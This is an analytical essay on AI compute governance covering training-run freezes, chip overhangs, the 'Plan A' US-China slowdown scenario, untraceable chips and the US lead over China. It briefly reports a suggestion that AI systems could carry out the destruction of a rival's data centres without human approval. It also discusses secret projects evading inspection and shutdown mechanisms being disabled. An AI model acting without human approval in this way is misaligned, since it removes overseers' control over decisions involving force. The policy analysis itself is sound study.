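He asks how much worse GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018, and whether a developer today could quickly carry out a run of 10^28 FLOP without wasting much of the compute. Hardware probably wouldn't prevent a large jump. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* finds that a national project that pooled American resources could reach, by the end of 2027, the scale expected for the end of the decade.

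Experience is harder to pool, and a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, which help produce the next model. A freeze interrupts this cycle, so Stein-Perlman considers a full catch-up unlikely. His argument is weaker if companies can keep selling their existing models and running experiments, as they could under most of the proposed caps.

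Stein-Perlman mostly accepts the last premise, that late, rapid progress is worse than steady progress. Like the supporters of a surgical pause, he thinks time is most valuable when models are nearly dangerous, and a burst of progress would shorten that period. He therefore prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of large runs, to a ceiling that expires on a fixed date.

Governments can't do much about whether developers would catch up after a cap, but they can decide how it is supposed to end. The overhang is therefore more a reason to plan the release in advance than a reason to have no cap. However, even while a cap is in place, if someone trained a dangerous model in secret, a larger stock of chips would allow many more copies of it to run.

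### Ending a three-year freeze

Suppose, for illustration, that governments freeze the size of the largest training run for three years while the chip stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. When the freeze ends, about 15.6 times (2.5^3) as much compute is available as when it began.

If governments simply lift the freeze, a developer whose share of the world's chips has not changed can make its next training run 15.6 times as large. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 18 points on Epoch's capability index. Frontier models have recently taken 15 months to improve that much, but this gain would take only as long as one training run.

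Governments could instead let the limit rise fivefold a year. Without the freeze, the largest run would have grown 2.5-fold a year along with the chip stock, and it would still be growing. Under the rising limit, runs gain on that path by a factor of 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 each year, so:

years to close the gap = log(15.6) ÷ log(2) = 4.0

The table shows how long it takes at other rates. In the last column, weak demand slows the stock's growth to 1.5-fold a year, so the gap is only 3.4-fold when the freeze ends.

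| Permitted growth after the freeze | Years to close the gap if the stock grows 2.5× a year | Years if it grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | Never | 2.4 |
| 4× a year | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 5× a year | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10× a year | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| No limit | One training run | One training run |

Fivefold growth a year is close to the rate at which the largest runs grew before the freeze. Raising the limit at that rate therefore holds developers to about their old pace, even if they could catch up much faster. But the limit has to stay in force for four years after the freeze, or seven years in all. If a new government abolishes it one year into the release, developers will already have enough chips for a run almost eight times as large as the limit allowed.

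If governments also hold chip production at its current level during the freeze, the stock of chips grows only 2.8-fold in three years instead of 15.6-fold. The smaller overhang makes lifting the freeze less fragile.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal would let the chip stock grow enormously and try to make it safe by other means. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

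Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text, describes it in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming models convinces the US government that it can't control AI while racing China, so it proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Neither country trusts the other, so they start by taking joint control of the few companies that design and make AI chips, tracing the chips that already exist, and moving nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Equipment in these data centres shows each government what the other's chips are doing. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop.

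The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. Companies keep training and selling models, and chip production continues. Forethought, a research organisation that gave feedback on a draft, uses the plan's supplement to calculate the growth in compute in its critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. That makes it roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040.

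Better algorithms, by contrast, arrive slowly. Companies may look for them but must publish any they find, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The group prefers to gain capability from chips because inspectors can guard a building full of chips much more easily than they can stop an algorithm from spreading. Plentiful chips also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as using only models that reason in readable text rather than in numbers no human can follow.

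In the scenario, the two countries stop raising the ceiling on AI ability in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep the models in secure data centres and use millions or billions of copies for research, mainly on how to make more powerful systems reliably do what people intend. They go further only once they are very confident in the results, around 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that meanwhile roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans still in paid work by the mid-2030s.

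Alexander says the group doesn't want a longer delay because arms-control agreements tend to break down, secret projects would have more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on ordinary research equipment.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well, 50% with a simple ten-year slowdown under harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show that a supporter of Plan A considers even a crude cap much better than nothing. The co-author also warns that a badly run or premature slowdown could do harm by using up political support and leaving more chips for a later race.

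### Chips that inspectors cannot find

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could find many of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are missing. That would be about 2% of the stock if it reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, fairly close to the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project's estimate leaves untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten searched only public records, while inspectors under a treaty would have the companies' own records.

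The missing 1.5% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is 750,000. With the same chip speed and utilisation as before, these could perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is within the range of estimates for today's largest run. This assumes that one government hides all of them and can connect them for a single run. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a lower figure of about 0.5% of world compute for what a competent secret Chinese project could divert. That would still be enough for a run of nearly 10^27 FLOP.

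Hidden chips would therefore be a serious problem for a ceiling on the size of training runs. They matter less under Plan A, because the legal projects soon have thousands of times more compute. The group calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate. The co-author still sees about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the legal projects or comes close enough to force them to speed up. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that this part of the analysis is very uncertain, and team members had different intuitions about it.

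Home computers and phones look like a smaller risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used specialised AI chips. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could organise that secretly, but better algorithms would reduce the number of devices needed.

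### If the agreement fails

A co-author of the plan estimates a 50% chance that such an agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, or 19% over the first three years. By then, the world would have 100 times as much compute as when the agreement began.

Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder stored beside a fire. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A breakdown in 2033 would then make the explosion 25 times faster than without the plan, shortening a year-long process to two weeks. A breakdown in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, shortening the same process to about a day. These figures depend heavily on the factor of five. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, the process would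 take about five weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and four days after one in 2040, which is still very little time for a government to respond.

The overhang also includes algorithms, because a country that leaves the agreement could immediately use all the published methods that the consortium had banned. Each country would know that the other could do this, so fear that a rival was about to cheat could be a reason to cheat first.

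The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement fails, each side can destroy the other's data centres, or its own before the other can seize them. To make this possible, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other country. Both countries keep a smaller reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the agreement, so that they would return to roughly the old balance of power if the data centres were destroyed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that building the data centres farther from the rival would make a war over them more likely, and would also make them more likely to survive.

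Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The violator could copy its models to another site, disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend the buildings. With more than two major AI powers, it also becomes hard to decide whose data centres each power should have within reach.

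The main difficulty is that a government might not carry out the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation gives each side a reason not to strike, but this plan requires each side to be willing to strike even though it would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by the 2030s would make up most of the economy. A president who was less worried about AI than the one who signed the agreement might prefer to race. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval, but this would mean trusting AI with a decision to bomb another country's property.

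How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one would add little risk. If the risk were only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could raise it considerably.

### Limiting the chips instead

Forethought tentatively prefers the opposite approach, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres, then let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement failed, far fewer unused chips would be available for a race.

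This has two large drawbacks. Developers would be less able to use safe but inefficient methods, and better algorithms can leak to secret projects, which chips can't. The hidden chips would also remain a constant fraction of the total instead of shrinking to almost nothing. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, or that run badly on any hardware a secret project is likely to have.

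In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that helped with the plan, proposes a similar variant called Plan A*. Heavy restrictions on chip supply would slow algorithmic progress, and the contributor thinks this alone could often add a delay of 15 to 30 years. That seems optimistic. If the danger level is 2.5 OOM away, the middle of the range used earlier, and training runs stop growing, a 15-year delay requires algorithms to improve by less than 1.5× a year, which is slower than even the rate found in the small training experiments. A 30-year delay requires 1.2× a year.

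Another participant objects that researchers may discover a method so efficient that a dangerous model needs only modest hardware, and then no limit on data centres would help. That participant wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, whereas Plan A requires it. A third participant replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This estimate is close to the finding by Gundlach and colleagues but rests on an equally uncertain extrapolation. If the estimate is wrong, limiting chips and guarding them would both fail, and compulsory publication would make the failure worse.

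### A slowdown in the United States alone

Both plans need China's agreement. If the United States slowed down alone, the effect would depend on the size of its lead and on how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this figure measures how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. How long China would take to reach today's American level has to be forecast separately. This is why the AI Futures Project can expect China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though it estimates that the current lead is shorter.

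ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports an estimate by IFP of how far American AI developers lead Chinese ones. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with compute in the past. IFP estimates that distillation from American models shortens this lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than that in total, because they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, use published ideas and steal secrets. It concludes that limits on American compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

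IFP's figures make it possible to estimate the size of that part. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American research compute removes a little over three of the 13 months. The table shows the eventual effect if distillation continues to recover half of whatever lead remains. The table is only an illustration, and it assumes that China's compute grows as it would have anyway.

| American compute for improving models | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
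|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 10 months | 5 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| Cut to a tenth | 2 months | 1 month |

ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for moderate limits. But the AI Futures Project's rule would leave companies 5% of their compute for making better models. A developer that now uses half its compute for this would have to cut that use by 90%, and most of the lead would eventually disappear.

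If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese developers would lose six months of new material to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap between them to stay the same or widen. But the delay wouldn't slow the American companies' own progress, so it can't replace a cap.

These estimates assume that copying is very valuable to Chinese developers. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China keeps pace only with American help. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), however, accepts that data from frontier models are useful but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress. If so, China would slow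 down much less when the United States did.

A test of this may already be under way. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Tom's Hardware reports that the loss of distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Export controls may widen it further. IFP has estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026. On the scale used in the table, that advantage would amount to a lead of 14 to 18 months before accounting for distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a higher estimate, equating a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years.

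The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. American companies would then use the chips they had accumulated during the slowdown. This overhang helps make a slowdown by one country politically possible, because it protects that country against being overtaken. But it offers that protection only if developers can catch up quickly, and using it would produce the burst of progress that opponents of caps warn about.

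### Which steps governments can undo

Some of these steps can be undone within weeks, and others can't be undone at all.

| Step | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Moving chips from training to inference | Permission to train again, and a few weeks |
| Freezing the size of training runs | A new limit, though a sudden release brings a burst of progress |
| Stopping new chip factories | Two to four years of construction |
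| Building many more chips | Destroying them or locking them away, against the wishes of everyone who uses them |
| Letting chips go untracked | A search that is likely to miss some |
| Publishing a better algorithm | Impossible |
| Training a dangerous model | Deleting every copy, which no government can prove it has done |

Forethought prefers limiting chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later if algorithms prove too hard to control or if inspectors can reliably detect cheating. If governments instead build the chips first and then find that they can't protect them, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that by then support much of the economy.

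The argument is strong for chips, but relying on algorithms for progress also has irreversible effects. Each better method that leaks permanently reduces the compute a secret project needs. Limiting chips keeps the most options open only if governments also slow the spread of new algorithms, and inspectors would find that the hardest part of either plan to verify.
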